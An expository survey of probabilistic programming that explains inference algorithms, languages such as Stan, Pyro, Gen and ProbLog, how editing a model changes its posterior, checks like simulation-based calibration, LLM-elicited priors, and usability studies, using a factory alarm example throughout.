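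The crudest approximation is to run the program many times and keep only the runs that match the data. Staton, in *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning*, applies this to an opinion poll of 100 people that splits 51 to 49 in a candidate's favor. The program draws the candidate's true share of the vote uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then draws 100 votes. After millions of runs, the candidate has a majority in 58% of the runs that reproduce the poll. About one run in 101 matches the poll, so the method is practical here. If the program had to reproduce each person's answer in order, practically no runs would match.

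Importance sampling avoids this waste by keeping every run and giving it a weight. The user supplies the program, the data and a proposal *q*, a distribution from which the engine draws the latent variables. Each run then gets the weight

*W* = *p*(*x*, *y*) / *q*(*x*)

The output is a set of weighted runs, and their average weight estimates the marginal likelihood. If the proposal is the prior, each weight is the probability of the observations, *p*(*y* | *x*), and the method is called likelihood weighting.

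In 1,000 such runs of the alarm program, about 882 would contain neither cause but carry only 15% of the total weight. About 20 would contain a fault and carry 32%, so the answer depends heavily on those 20 runs. If only 15 runs happened to contain a fault, the estimate would drop from 0.317 to about 0.26. A better proposal might draw a fault half the time. To correct for the exaggeration, the weights of runs with a fault would be multiplied by 0.04 and those of runs without one by 1.96. Good proposals are hard to find for larger programs, though a neural network can learn to make them. Van de Meent and colleagues call likelihood weighting a "guess and check" algorithm, because a run gets a high weight only if its sampled values are reasonably good guesses for every latent variable, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially with the number of `sample` statements.

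Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts from one trace and improves it by small changes. In the Metropolis–Hastings version, the engine proposes a new trace *x*′ and accepts it with probability

min(1, *p*(*x*′, *y*) *q*(*x* | *x*′) / [*p*(*x*, *y*) *q*(*x*′ | *x*)])

where *q*(*x*′ | *x*) is the probability of proposing *x*′ from *x*. If the engine rejects the proposal, it keeps the old trace for another step. The formula uses only a ratio of scores, so the marginal likelihood, which is the hard part of Bayes' rule, cancels out. The output is a long sequence of traces in which, eventually, each one appears as often as its posterior probability requires. Gibbs sampling, the method behind BUGS, is a close relative that scores every possible value of one variable and picks among them in proportion to the scores.

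Suppose the current trace of the alarm program has a heat wave and no fault. If the engine picks `heat` and redraws it from the prior as false, the chance of an alarm would fall from 0.307 to 0.01, so the engine accepts this change only 3.3% of the time. To add a fault, the engine has to pick `fault`, which it does on half the steps, and then draw true, which has a 2% chance. This happens on about one step in a hundred, so a chain of 50 steps may well contain no fault. In larger programs, two good explanations may be separated by many bad ones. A chain can then stay near one of them for its entire run, and its output will look stable while missing half the posterior. Users commonly start several chains from different places and check that they agree, but this catches the problem only if some chain finds the other explanation.

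Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the main algorithm in Stan, makes larger moves that the engine still usually accepts. It treats the current values as the position of a ball on a landscape where low ground means a high score, gives the ball a random push and simulates its path. This requires the slope of the landscape, which software can derive automatically from the program. HMC still produces a sequence of traces, but it covers the posterior much faster when there are many continuous quantities. It works poorly where the landscape has very narrow valleys or where high ridges separate the low areas. It also requires every run to have the same latent variables, and they must be continuous. The alarm program fails this last condition because `fault` can only be `true` or `false`, with no values in between.

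For data that arrive in order, sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) is often a better choice. A longer program might follow the alarm hour by hour through a day, during which faults and heat waves can begin and end. The engine runs many copies of this program and pauses them all at each hour's `observe`. It weights each copy by how well its history explains the alarm so far, duplicates copies with high weights, drops most of those with low weights, and continues to the next hour. Likelihood weighting would run every copy to the end of the day, including those that explain the alarm poorly. The output is again a set of weighted traces with an estimate of the marginal likelihood.

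SMC works well if a history that fits the data at noon tends to fit it in the evening too. If only an improbable event in the morning can explain the evening's alarms, the engine may already have dropped every copy that contained that event. After many rounds, the surviving copies also tend to descend from a few early ones, so they represent the first hours poorly. Every run also has to reach the stopping points in the same order, so no stopping point can be inside a branch that only some runs take.

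Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The user chooses a family of simple distributions *q*(*x*; *λ*), and the engine adjusts the settings *λ* to maximise

ℒ(*λ*) = E[log *p*(*x*, *y*) − log *q*(*x*; *λ*)] = log *p*(*y*) − KL(*q* ‖ posterior)

Here E is the average over traces drawn from *q*, and KL measures how far *q* is from the posterior. KL is never negative, so ℒ is a lower bound on the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, and raising the bound brings *q* closer to the posterior. The output is a compact distribution that an engine can sample from quickly. The method scales to large datasets, but reaching a good fit can take a while; van de Meent and colleagues estimate that a general-purpose version needs a million samples or more.

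It typically fails when the chosen family is too simple to represent the posterior. A common choice treats all the latent variables as independent. In the alarm program, however, once the alarm has sounded, learning that one cause is present makes the other less likely. An independent approximation with the correct probability for each cause would give an 18% chance that both are present, when the true figure is 3%. The optimiser reduces this mismatch by shifting probability towards the heat wave. The best fit in this family gives a fault a probability of 0.163, about half the correct 0.317, and more computing time cannot improve it. A family in which heat depends on fault would recover the exact answer.

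### What different languages can express

In some languages, such as BUGS and Stan, every program has a fixed, finite set of random variables. An engine can draw up the complete network of variables before inference starts, which is why methods such as Gibbs sampling and HMC work well there. These languages cover much of applied statistics, such as trends, surveys, and clinical trials with patients grouped by hospital, but they have trouble with a radar screen that shows an unknown number of aircraft. The modeller can set a maximum number and give each possible aircraft an on–off switch, but this only approximates the original problem, which has no maximum. According to *Gen* (Cusumano-Towner, Saad and colleagues, 2018), Stan also cannot learn the structure of a model or work backwards through an existing software simulator. Even the alarm program does not fit Stan as written, because Stan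 does not allow unobserved yes-or-no quantities. The programmer would have to add up the four cases by hand inside the model.

Universal languages such as Church and Pyro do not limit the number of variables. A function can call itself, and one random choice can determine how many others follow. Zaiser and colleagues give the example of a program that sorts points on a plane into clusters. It draws the number of clusters, then a centre and shape for each, then a cluster for every point, so two runs may have quite different sets of variables. Church also has an instruction, `mem`, that stores random answers for reuse. Once the program has randomly chosen whether it rained on day 2, it returns the same answer every time, and the programmer never has to list the days. Goodman and colleagues used `mem` in a program that groups days into types not specified in advance, each with its own chance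 of rain. The flexibility of universal languages makes inference substantially harder.

Pyro deals with that difficulty mainly through variational inference. The user writes two programs, a model and a `guide` that describes the approximate posterior (Bingham 2018, *Pyro*). Each `sample` statement has a name, and Pyro conditions the model by matching those names with the names in the data. *Deep Probabilistic Programming Languages* (2018) notes that a Pyro program is built on Python, PyTorch and a library for numerical arrays, and that these layers can complicate the code for anyone who has to read it.

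Gen, from Mansinghka's group at MIT, lets users program the inference as well as the model. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues demonstrate this by writing three inference programs for the same model of points that mostly follow a straight line but include some outliers. The first redraws the slope, intercept and other settings from the prior, then updates which points it treats as outliers. The second starts from the ordinary best-fit line and adjusts it using gradients, as HMC does. The third repeatedly uses a classic line-fitting algorithm to suggest lines. The three programs reach a good explanation of the data at different speeds. On problems that included estimating a person's pose from a depth image, Gen was typically at least ten times faster than two other languages with customisable inference. Gen's designers made these comparisons themselves, and users need skill to achieve this speed.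 *Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022) warns that Gen can be challenging for beginners and has no fully automatic version of SMC.

ProbLog takes its form from logic programming, where a program is a list of facts and rules. The alarm program becomes:

```
0.02::fault.
0.10::heat.
0.9::alarm :- fault.
0.3::alarm :- heat.
0.01::alarm.
evidence(alarm).
query(fault).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and the number in front of a rule is the probability that the rule takes effect. ProbLog treats several rules for the same conclusion as independent causes, so it needs no equivalent of the variable `silent`, and it gives the same 0.317. Rules can also apply to whole classes of objects. For example, `0.9::alarm(M) :- fault(M)` covers every machine in a factory, and further rules could describe which machines share a power supply. ProbLog usually computes exact answers, but the time this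 takes can grow exponentially as the rules become more interdependent. Its basic form uses statements that are either true or false, so it suits relations between things better than continuous measurements or simulators.

Of these languages, ProbLog comes closest to knowledge that an expert could dictate, but it is also among the most limited in the models it can express. Church can express almost any model that a person or machine might write, but this range makes a general-purpose inference engine less likely to find the answer in reasonable time.

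### Where the algorithm matters to the user

Someone who edits a model can ignore the engine in principle, but often not in practice. A poor Metropolis–Hastings proposal, for instance, makes the engine slower without changing the posterior that it approaches in the long run, but people have to stop the engine at some point. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that practitioners routinely customise the algorithm to get acceptable results. A Pyro user who adds a latent variable to the model generally has to add it to the guide as well.

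How a model is written can also determine how fast it runs. When an engine moves one point to another cluster, only one term in the score changes, but a simple engine recalculates the terms for all *n* points. Zaiser and colleagues developed a way to reuse the unchanged terms, so that the time some steps take no longer grows with the size of the dataset. This works only if the program stores its clusters suitably. If it numbers them consecutively, deleting cluster 3 means renumbering the later ones and updating every point assigned to them. If each cluster has a unique name, the others stay as they are. The program with consecutive numbers can therefore be far slower on a large dataset, even though a reader would consider the two programs equivalent.

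Such shortcuts are easy to get wrong. Zaiser and colleagues found a bug in how Gen reuses earlier results. It produced an incorrect posterior for a simple two-cluster model, without any warning. An engineer who got 0.5 instead of 0.317 for the alarm could check the result by hand, but most programs are too large for that.

The score is not always a probability. For a continuous quantity, the chance of any exact value is zero, so languages use a density instead, which is a probability per unit of measurement. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (Saad, 2026) shows that Stan, Pyro, PyMC and Gen can all give wrong answers as a result. One example amounts to a fair coin that chooses between two instruments. The first shows any number from 0 to 1 with equal density, and the second shows exactly 0 or exactly 1 with equal probability. If the reading is exactly 1, it must have come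 from the second instrument, since the first has no chance of showing that value. But the program compares a density of 1 with a probability of 0.5 and gives the second instrument a posterior probability of only one third. If both scales ran from 0 to 1,000 instead, the density would be 0.001 and the answer would be 0.998, although only the units had changed.

The satellite analyst could run into this problem with her catalogue, where an entry in hours is exactly 24 but she might reasonably model an entry in minutes as a continuous measurement. A similar error arises when one branch of a program contains more continuous observations than another. Many languages also have an instruction that multiplies the score by any positive number the author chooses, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a program fits the data.

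Conditions that must hold exactly cause a different problem. Suppose *x* comes from a bell curve centred on 0, and someone observes that *x*² = 4. Then *x* is either 2 or −2, each with probability one half. No random draw will hit either value exactly, so some systems give every run a weight of zero and fail without reporting an error. Others require the user to treat the observation as slightly noisy, which changes the model and therefore the conclusions.

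In an earlier remedy, users put a small interval around each observed value and let its width shrink towards zero. This gives the right answer for the two instruments, but Saad proves that such limits do not in general combine into a consistent posterior. He derives a version of Bayes' rule that handles all these cases by comparing observations on a common scale across every branch of the program. The paper develops the mathematics but not a language that uses it. The right scale for one `observe` line depends on what the other branches contain, so someone reading only that line cannot always tell how much the observation will affect the posterior.

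## What happens when someone edits a probabilistic program

An edit changes, adds or removes factors in a trace's score and leaves the rest unchanged. The engine then computes the posterior from the product of the new set of factors. In *Bayesian workflow*, Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020) treat the parts of a model as modules that an analyst can swap, for example by replacing a bell curve with a longer-tailed distribution or treating a measurement as noisy instead of exact. They expect the analyst to fit a series of such models, some of them hopelessly wrong, and to learn from comparing them.

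### Shielding the sensor

In the alarm program, a heat wave sets off the alarm with probability 0.3. Suppose the factory fits a shield that protects the sensor from heat. The engineer changes one number:

```
if heat: silent = silent * (1 - 0.3)    # old
if heat: silent = silent * (1 - 0)      # new
```

The alarm then goes off, and she runs the program again.

| Fault | Heat wave | Old score | New score | Old posterior | New posterior |
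|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.00186 | 0.00180 | 0.033 | 0.065 |
| yes | no | 0.01622 | 0.01622 | 0.285 | 0.583 |
| no | yes | 0.03009 | 0.00098 | 0.528 | 0.035 |
| no | no | 0.00882 | 0.00882 | 0.155 | 0.317 |

Only traces with a heat wave use the edited number, and among them only the score for a heat wave without a fault changes much. That trace was the most probable explanation of the alarm before the edit, and now it accounts for almost none of the total score. The two traces without a heat wave keep the same scores, but their shares of the total roughly double because it falls from 0.0570 to 0.0278.

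Given an alarm, the probability of a fault rises from 0.317 to 0.648. The probability of a heat wave falls from 0.561 to its prior, 0.10, because the alarm no longer carries any information about the weather. The priors stay at 0.02 for a fault and 0.10 for a heat wave.

The engineer did not have to update the 0.317, because the program never stored it. The program calculates every conclusion, so none can be left over from before the edit. In a neural network, by contrast, editing one fact often fails to update the facts that follow from it.

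Editing one line of a program can change its conclusions about things that line doesn't mention. Suppose there is a second machine beside the first, with the same probabilities and its own alarm, and both alarms are sounding. One heat wave could explain both, so the original program gives a heat wave a probability of 94% and a fault in the second machine only 10%. Once the first machine has its shield, only the second alarm is evidence of a heat wave, and the probability of a fault in the second machine rises to 32%, even though no line about that machine has changed. The new figure is correct, but someone who read only the edited line would probably not foresee it.

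The edit also applies only to alarms that sound after the factory fitted the shield. If the program learns from a year of records, the engineer needs to keep both numbers and add a condition that chooses between them by date.

### Other edits to the same program

Each row below makes one change to the original alarm program.

| Edit | What happens to the product | Probability of a fault while the alarm sounds |
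|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.317 |
| New constant: heat no longer triggers the alarm | The alarm's factor changes in traces with heat | 0.648 |
| New prior: faults have probability 0.04 | The fault's factor changes | 0.487 |
| New dependence: faults have probability 0.10 during a heat wave | The fault's factor now depends on heat | 0.412 |
| New observation: there is a heat wave | Traces without heat drop out | 0.058 |
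| Intervention: the engineer presses the alarm's test button | The alarm's factor disappears | 0.020 |

The effect of the new prior is easiest to follow in odds. The alarm is about 23 times as probable with a fault as without one, and the edit leaves this ratio alone:

posterior odds = prior odds × 23

Doubling a small prior therefore roughly doubles the posterior odds, from about 0.46 to 0.95.

To add the dependence, the engineer writes `fault = sample(bernoulli(0.10 if heat else 0.02))` and moves this line below the one that draws `heat`. Before the alarm sounds, learning of a heat wave now raises the probability of a fault from 2.8% to 10%, because heat damages machines. After the alarm sounds, learning of a heat wave lowers the probability from 41% to 25%, because heat can also set off the alarm without a fault. To remove a dependence, she deletes the line that creates it. For example,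 deleting the `if heat` line would have had the same effect as the shield edit.

### Hearing an alarm and setting one off

An alarm that goes off by itself is evidence of a fault. An alarm that the engineer sets off with the test button tells her nothing about the machine, so the probability of a fault stays at 2%. The first case is an observation and the second an intervention. In the program, the difference is a single line:

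```
observe(bernoulli(1 - silent), True)    # the alarm went off
alarm = True                            # someone set it off
```

The University of Oxford's *Causal graphical models*, a set of lecture notes, gives the general rule. An intervention on a variable removes the arrows that point into it. In the product, the factor for that variable disappears:

*p*(other variables | do(*x* = *x*₀)) = ∏ *p*(*v* | parents of *v*), for every *v* except *x*, with *x* set to *x*₀

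The notation "do" marks an intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen value. This can change the variables it affects, but not the variables that affect it. Suppose heat damages machines. Observing a fault might raise the probability of a heat wave from 10% to 36%, but if an engineer breaks the machine on purpose, the probability stays at 10%.

Observing a variable and setting it can lead to very different conclusions. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives the example of a hidden cause that is present with probability *p* and fully determines both *X* and *Y*, which have no effect on each other. Observing *X* = 1 makes *Y* = 1 certain, but setting *X* to 1 leaves the probability of *Y* = 1 at *p*. The difference is 1 − *p*, which is close to 1 when the hidden cause is rare. Observing and setting are easy to confuse because they lead to the same conclusions about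 everything else when the variable has no causes in the model, as with heat in the alarm program.

PyMC (2024) provides separate functions, `observe` and `do`. Each returns a new model and leaves the original unchanged, so a user can compare the two. Witty, Jensen and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian causal inference via probabilistic program synthesis*, wrote interventions as small functions that edit a program's source code. Their example concerns whether a student's belief in her own ability helps her succeed, when skill affects both. To model a hypothetical pill that fixes her belief, `b = 5` replaces the line that assigns it. Many real interventions instead shift a variable without fixing it, as when an advisor encourages her. The edit for encouragement keeps the original line and adds 3 to the mean, so her skill still influences her belief.

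Observational data cannot always show what causes what. *Interventional distributions and graph mutation with the do-operator* (Vincent, 2023) presents three programs in which *x* causes *y*, *y* causes *x*, or a third variable causes both. The programs, which follow a blog post by Ferenc Huszár, give the same joint distribution of *x* and *y*, so they make the same predictions from observed data. But setting *x* to 2 changes *y* only in the first. A central bank that has predicted inflation well from interest rates could run into this problem when it begins to change the rates itself.

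The direction of causation has to come from experiments or from somebody's knowledge. Witty and colleagues simulated ten students in each of four settings, one observational and three experimental, using a program in which belief did affect success. The inference engine assigned this link a low probability from the observational data alone, and the probability rose as they added the experimental data. This was a single small simulation, but it shows how a program can combine both kinds of data if its author has written down which data are observational and which are experimental.

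### When the data outweigh the edit

A new prior may change the posterior very little. Suppose an expert describes a success rate with a Beta distribution. Beta(*a*, *b*) has mean *a*/(*a* + *b*) and acts much like a record of *a* earlier successes and *b* earlier failures. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the posterior mean is

(*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

The expert starts with Beta(2, 8), whose mean is 0.2, and later changes it to Beta(8, 2), whose mean is 0.8. With 30 successes in 100 trials, the edit moves the posterior mean only from 32/110 = 0.291 to 38/110 = 0.345, because the prior has the weight of just ten trials. With 3 successes in 10 trials, the same edit would move the posterior mean from 0.25 to 0.55.

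The program should behave this way if the data are sound. An expert who distrusts the data needs to edit the part of the program that describes how the data came about, as the satellite analyst did when she allowed for clerks who enter hours.

Replacing the `sample` statement with the constant 0.8 would fix the posterior at 0.8 whatever the data, even though these data are about 10²⁵ times less probable at a rate of 0.8 than at a rate of 0.3. Constants therefore need more scrutiny than priors, because conditioning on data cannot change them.

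### When the data cannot test the edit

Suppose a factory receives fault reports about 30% of its machines, and its program models this figure as the share of faulty machines multiplied by the probability that someone reports a fault. The data constrain only the product. If the manager assumes that staff report 90% of faults, the program estimates that about 33% of the machines are faulty. If she changes the assumption to 50%, the estimate rises to 60%. Both versions predict reports about 30% of machines, so more reports would not show which version is right. Statisticians say that such parameters are not identified.

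A milder form is common in practice. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which models how language models make decisions, found two parameters whose joint posterior was strongly correlated and barely narrower than the prior. This can happen even when the model and the inference engine are correct, because the data contain too little information about the parameters.

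Two names in a program can also swap meanings. *Simulation-based calibration checking in model development workflow* (Modrák, 2022), a worked example for the *Bayesian Workflow book* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2026), models two subspecies of an animal that leave different numbers of droppings. The program didn't specify which subspecies was number 1, so exchanging the two averages and reversing the mixing proportion explained the data equally well. In one simulation, the true averages were 3.1 and 4.3 on a logarithmic scale, but the engine's posterior mean was 3.4 for both. Modrák fixed this by requiring the first average to be the smaller one.

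A program can also fit its data well and still be wrong about the world. *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (Jarma, Dall and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2014 analysis of gene activity in different species. A year later, other researchers found that species was confounded with the batches in which the samples were processed, which undermined the conclusions. Editing the species effect in such a model would change its conclusions in an orderly way, but they would still rest on the wrong explanation.

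### Edits that go wrong quietly

Modrák deliberately made an easy mistake while tidying a Stan program. He gave one coefficient a new prior with a standard deviation of 2 but left in a line that gave all the coefficients a prior with a standard deviation of 1. Stan multiplied the two, which produced a single prior with a standard deviation of 0.89 for that coefficient. Someone who adds a new prior and forgets to remove the old one gets the same kind of result, and the program runs without an error or warning.

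An earlier version of that program declared a parameter, `alpha`, with a prior, but left it out of the formula that predicts the data. Editing this prior would change only the reported `alpha`. In another example, from *RefineStat* (Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic, 2025), a PyMC program supplies a variance where the language expects a standard deviation, so an intended standard deviation of 3 becomes 9.

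Jarma and colleagues tested random edits by running a standard tool that alters code, for example by swapping a plus for a minus, on PyMC models that had passed their checks. Most of the 3,797 altered programs crashed, and most of the rest gave nearly the same distributions as before. Changed numbers caused the most failed checks, 133 from 1,526 alterations, though many of these probably involved the length of a list instead of a probability. Clumsy edits therefore tend to be easy to notice, but the mistakes that Modrák and Kanda describe are valid code, and people who understand the language can make them.

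### Checks after an edit

Before using the data, an analyst can run a prior predictive check by drawing parameters from the edited prior, simulating datasets and judging whether they look possible. This catches priors that have unexpected effects once they pass through the rest of the program. Logistic regression, for example, turns a number *x* into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). To express ignorance, an analyst might widen the prior on *x* from a standard deviation of 1 to 10. This raises the share of simulated probabilities below 10% or above 90% from 3% to 83%, so the wider prior strongly favors extreme probabilities. *Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (2017) recommends priors that generate plausible datasets with a wider range than the real one, without trying to match it closely.

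After the engine runs, convergence diagnostics test whether it has explored the posterior properly. The best known, R-hat, compares the variation between several chains with the variation within each. A value near 1 means that the chains agree. The effective sample size estimates how many independent draws the chains are equivalent to. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also reports "divergences", places where its simulated ball went off course. When the names could swap places in the droppings model, R-hat reached 2.1, which clearly indicated that the chains disagreed.

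These diagnostics are useful but can miss problems. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which R-hat missed a bias even with very long chains. Divergence warnings caught that case, but they have missed others and sometimes appear when nothing is wrong. An edit can also turn a posterior that the engine handles well into one that it doesn't, so a clean result before the edit doesn't guarantee that the engine will handle the edited program well.

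In a posterior predictive check, the analyst simulates new data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data. An alarm program that leaves out heat waves might learn a higher rate of spontaneous alarms and still match the yearly total. The analyst would find the missing cause only by comparing hot days with cool ones. The check is also somewhat lenient because it tests the model on the same data used to fit it. It could not distinguish between Vincent's three programs.

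Simulation-based calibration (SBC) looks for errors in the code and the engine. It has four steps:

1. Draw parameter values from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from them.
3. Run the engine on this dataset to get posterior draws.
4. For each parameter, count how many of these draws lie below the value from step 1.

The value from step 1 is a correct posterior draw for the simulated dataset, so it should be equally likely to take any rank among the other draws. The analyst repeats the steps many times and looks for ranks that occur too often. For example, if the true values fall at the extremes too often, the engine's posteriors are too narrow.

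SBC exposed the double prior after ten simulations. The missing `alpha` was harder to find. A parameter unaffected by the data always passes, because its posterior equals its prior, which is what step 1 draws from. Modrák clearly detected the error with 20 simulations by also ranking the likelihood, which depends on all the parameters and the data. Estimates from so few simulations are imprecise, however. With eight usable simulations of the droppings model, a supposed 90% interval could have contained anywhere from 40% to 93% of the true values.

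According to *BayesFlow 2* (2026), simulation-based calibration (SBC) usually requires running the engine hundreds of times, and passing it does not prove that a program is correct. Errors in opposite directions can cancel across the prior, and averaging can hide a failure in a small region. Säilynoja and colleagues therefore start from the posterior for the real data, simulate further data from it, and run the engine on both datasets together. In a model of 50 groups with five measurements each, this exposed a problem that ordinary SBC missed even after many simulations. Neither version can reveal that the model describes the world incorrectly, because the simulated data come from the model.

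Sensitivity analysis measures how much the conclusions depend on a choice. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, raise the prior or the likelihood to a power *α*. Values above 1 strengthen it and values below 1 weaken it. Strengthening the prior requires no new run of the engine, because each existing draw *θ* simply gets the weight

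*p*(*θ*)^(*α* − 1)

Squaring the expert's Beta(8, 2) prior gives Beta(15, 3) and raises the posterior mean from 0.345 to 0.381. Squaring the likelihood instead, which is like seeing the same data twice, lowers the mean to 0.324. When both changes shift the posterior noticeably, the prior and the data conflict. When only the change to the prior does, the data contain little information about that parameter, as with the reporting rate in the factory. Kallioinen and colleagues caution against adjusting a prior until the warnings stop. The method cannot move a prior's centre without changing its width, so it may miss some kinds of sensitivity.

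Many analysts try a few other priors. Odnoblyudova, Dellaporta and Briol (2026), in *A computationally-tractable measure of global sensitivity for sampling-based Bayesian inference*, point out that this can miss a reasonable prior that leads to a quite different conclusion. They search a whole range of plausible settings for the one that changes the posterior most. To limit the computation, they compare the slopes of the old and new posteriors at draws from the old one, so the engine runs only once. The measure depends on how the analyst expresses the parameters, for example as a variance or its logarithm.

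Software can run many such checks automatically. Jarma and colleagues turned advice from a popular textbook into 17 tests and tried them on 59 PyMC models. They ran 123 combinations of test and model 200 times each, and only six gave inconsistent results, all involving complex models. Each test correctly failed at least one model, although the researchers had to create some of the faulty models themselves. An analyst could rerun such tests after every edit, as programmers do with other software.

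### Where a new prior comes from

If the conclusions are sensitive to a prior, it matters where the prior's numbers came from. Statisticians have long studied how to get these numbers from experts, which is called prior elicitation. Experts can be overconfident, and formal procedures such as SHELF keep a record of how the experts arrived at their figures.

An easier approach is to ask a language model for the priors. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) gives a model the statistical formula and a description of the problem, such as possible risk factors for a disease, and asks it for priors on the coefficients. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, audited this practice with Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on datasets small enough for the prior to affect the results. They included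 New York housing data from after the models' training to reduce the chance that the models had memorised the answers.

With 20 training examples, the elicited priors reduced prediction error on the housing data by 5.8% compared with the best conventional prior. They helped slightly on two other benchmarks and increased the average error on a fourth. In another test, they helped on six of 18 problems and hurt on four. When Zou and Liu hid the variable names, Claude returned the same neutral prior every time, so the benefit came from what the names meant.

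An average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one, because the errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings and the two companies' models. Treating such answers as independent expert opinions therefore produces a prior that is far too narrow. The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also unreliable: their intervals contained the true value anywhere from 10% to 100% of the time.

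Much of the shared error came from misinterpreting coefficients. In a model of house prices, for example, the coefficient for the number of rooms describes the effect of an extra room when floor area and everything else stay the same, but the language models tended to report how price varies with each feature taken alone. Human experts could easily make the same mistake.

Zou and Liu's remedy keeps the language model's central estimate but chooses the prior width that gives the data the highest marginal likelihood. If the estimate is far off, the prior widens and has less influence. This cut the damage from a wrong estimate to a quarter, measured against a conventional prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1.

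## How well people read and edit probabilistic programs

The engineer who shields the alarm's sensor has to read the program, change the right line and predict the effect. Few studies have examined whether people can do these things, and they seldom test the three skills separately.

Blackwell, Kohn and colleagues observed in *Usability of Probabilistic Programming Languages* (2019) that hardly anyone had studied whether people can use these languages, apart from a few experiments by members of their own group. They distinguished researchers, who make up most current users, from students and from people with data and a practical problem but no special training. The idea of a shared language depends mainly on this last group.

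Many people in that group already use spreadsheets. Blackwell and colleagues cite a conjecture that ten times as many people do probabilistic programming in spreadsheets as in the mainstream languages, using random-number formulas or commercial add-ons. These tools draw random inputs and calculate the outputs, but they don't work backwards from data to causes, so their users get no practice with inference. Two of the paper's authors were developing nocell, a language whose programs produce a spreadsheet with a mean and standard deviation for each output. The paper doesn't describe any test of nocell with spreadsheet users.

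### Reading a program

Even specialists read the same program differently. Blackwell's co-authors disagreed about whether a Stan program describes a model or gives instructions for computing a score. Either view works until the engine fails, and then an expert may need to read the program as instructions to find out why.

*A Live, Multiple-Representation Probabilistic Programming Environment For Novices* (2016) reports the most direct test of reading. It presents an editor that shows the code next to a diagram of the variables and a chart of each variable's distribution. Sixteen people described and debugged programs with this editor and with a text-only one. With the extra views, they needed less time and fewer keystrokes, were more confident, and were more likely to explain how the variables depended on one another instead of paraphrasing the code. However, greater speed and confidence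 do not show that their descriptions were more accurate.

In *Domain-specific probabilistic programming with Multiverse Explorer*, Blackwell, Raymond and colleagues replaced program text with pictures. Their system represents traffic as a timeline of each car's decisions. It simulates the scene 1,000 times and overlays the results as semi-transparent "ghost" cars, which look more solid where more simulations agree. Eighteen people from a university, with an average age of 22, tried it for 40 minutes. After a tutorial, 78% could make one car's turn depend on another car's indicator, and 67% could coordinate the timing of two turns. The study didn't compare the system with another tool, so we can't tell whether ordinary code would have been harder.

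In the next task, half the participants saw only the timeline and half saw only the animation, and they had to explain what would happen. Everyone in one group was right, compared with 44% in the other. The animation group did better according to the paper's text, but the timeline group did better according to its tables. The participants' remarks support the text. One who had only the timeline said, "It's like I'm driving the cars blindfolded." If the text is correct, people who had just learned to edit the timeline often could not work out what it would produce.

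The participants also had to find a simulation in which the yellow car crashed, which is the simplest form of conditioning. Only 44% set up the filter correctly. But once participants had found a crash, some of them with a hint, they correctly answered 97% of the questions about what caused it and how to prevent it.

### Predicting what a program implies

People can be good at the reasoning a program expresses without being able to read the program. Noah Goodman and his colleagues wrote a short Church program about tug-of-war. Each player has a fixed strength but is sometimes lazy and pulls with only half of it. A team's pull is the sum of its members' pulls, and the team that pulls harder wins. People saw the results of some matches and judged how strong a player was. The program's predictions correlated at 0.98 with their average judgements.

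This is good evidence that people use something like these concepts to think about such contests. The program needs only a few lines to derive that beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one, and that a weak partner partly excuses a defeat. A reader who already thinks in terms of strength and laziness should find such a program easier to learn than one built from unfamiliar quantities.

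But the participants never saw any code. Renaming `strength` as `x7` and `lazy` as `q` would produce a program few people could follow, but its predictions and the 0.98 correlation would not change. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so a program whose predictions were all half as extreme as people's judgements could still have a correlation of 1. And the average of many people's judgements can be accurate even when most of those people are inaccurate.

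People do much worse when they have to reason about probabilities explicitly. Blackwell and colleagues quote two people who wrote a book on teaching probability and concluded after years of work that people find it difficult because it "is unintuitive and difficult". In their example, two coins are tossed, you learn that one of them came up tails, and you have to give the probability that the other is heads. Many people say 50%, but the paper's answer is 67%, because two of the three remaining combinations contain a head.

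The puzzle's English wording fits two different programs. If the program conditions on at least one coin showing tails, the answer is indeed two thirds. If it conditions on a randomly chosen coin showing tails, the answer is one half. Writing the program settles the ambiguity, but this helps only readers who notice which condition the code contains.

Taka, Stein and Williamson (2022), in *Does Interacting Help Users Better Understand the Structure of Probabilistic Models?*, tested whether pictures help people see how the variables in a model affect one another. They recruited 26 people without requiring any knowledge of statistics and showed them scatter plots of every pair of variables. Half the participants could also select a range of values for one variable and watch the distributions of the others change, which amounts to conditioning by hand. All participants answered the same 19 multiple-choice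 questions about three models.

Interaction clearly improved accuracy on four questions, mostly about an unusual model. That model drew a number uniformly between *a* − *c* and *a* + *c*, and a third quantity, *b*, had no effect on the number. The shape of the static plot misled people into seeing a connection with *b*. Those who could select different values of *b* saw that nothing else changed. Interaction made little difference on most of the other questions. Only about half of each group correctly identified the formula behind a standard regression model.

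Interaction also made people more confident, including on one question where it did not make them more accurate. This is a risk when making models easier to edit, because people who are wrongly confident about what a model implies are less likely to check. Earlier studies of interactive graphics for Bayesian problems, which Taka and colleagues review, had mixed results. Interaction substantially helped beginners in one study and produced no improvement in another. In a third, adding interaction to a tree diagram made people's answers worse.

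Specialists can also misjudge what their own code implies. Jarma and colleagues open with a short PyMC program that estimates the concentration of organisms in a liquid from the number of samples in which something grows. They recommend checking that a vague prior on the concentration also gives a vague prior on the chance of growth, then mention that their own example has a small bug here.

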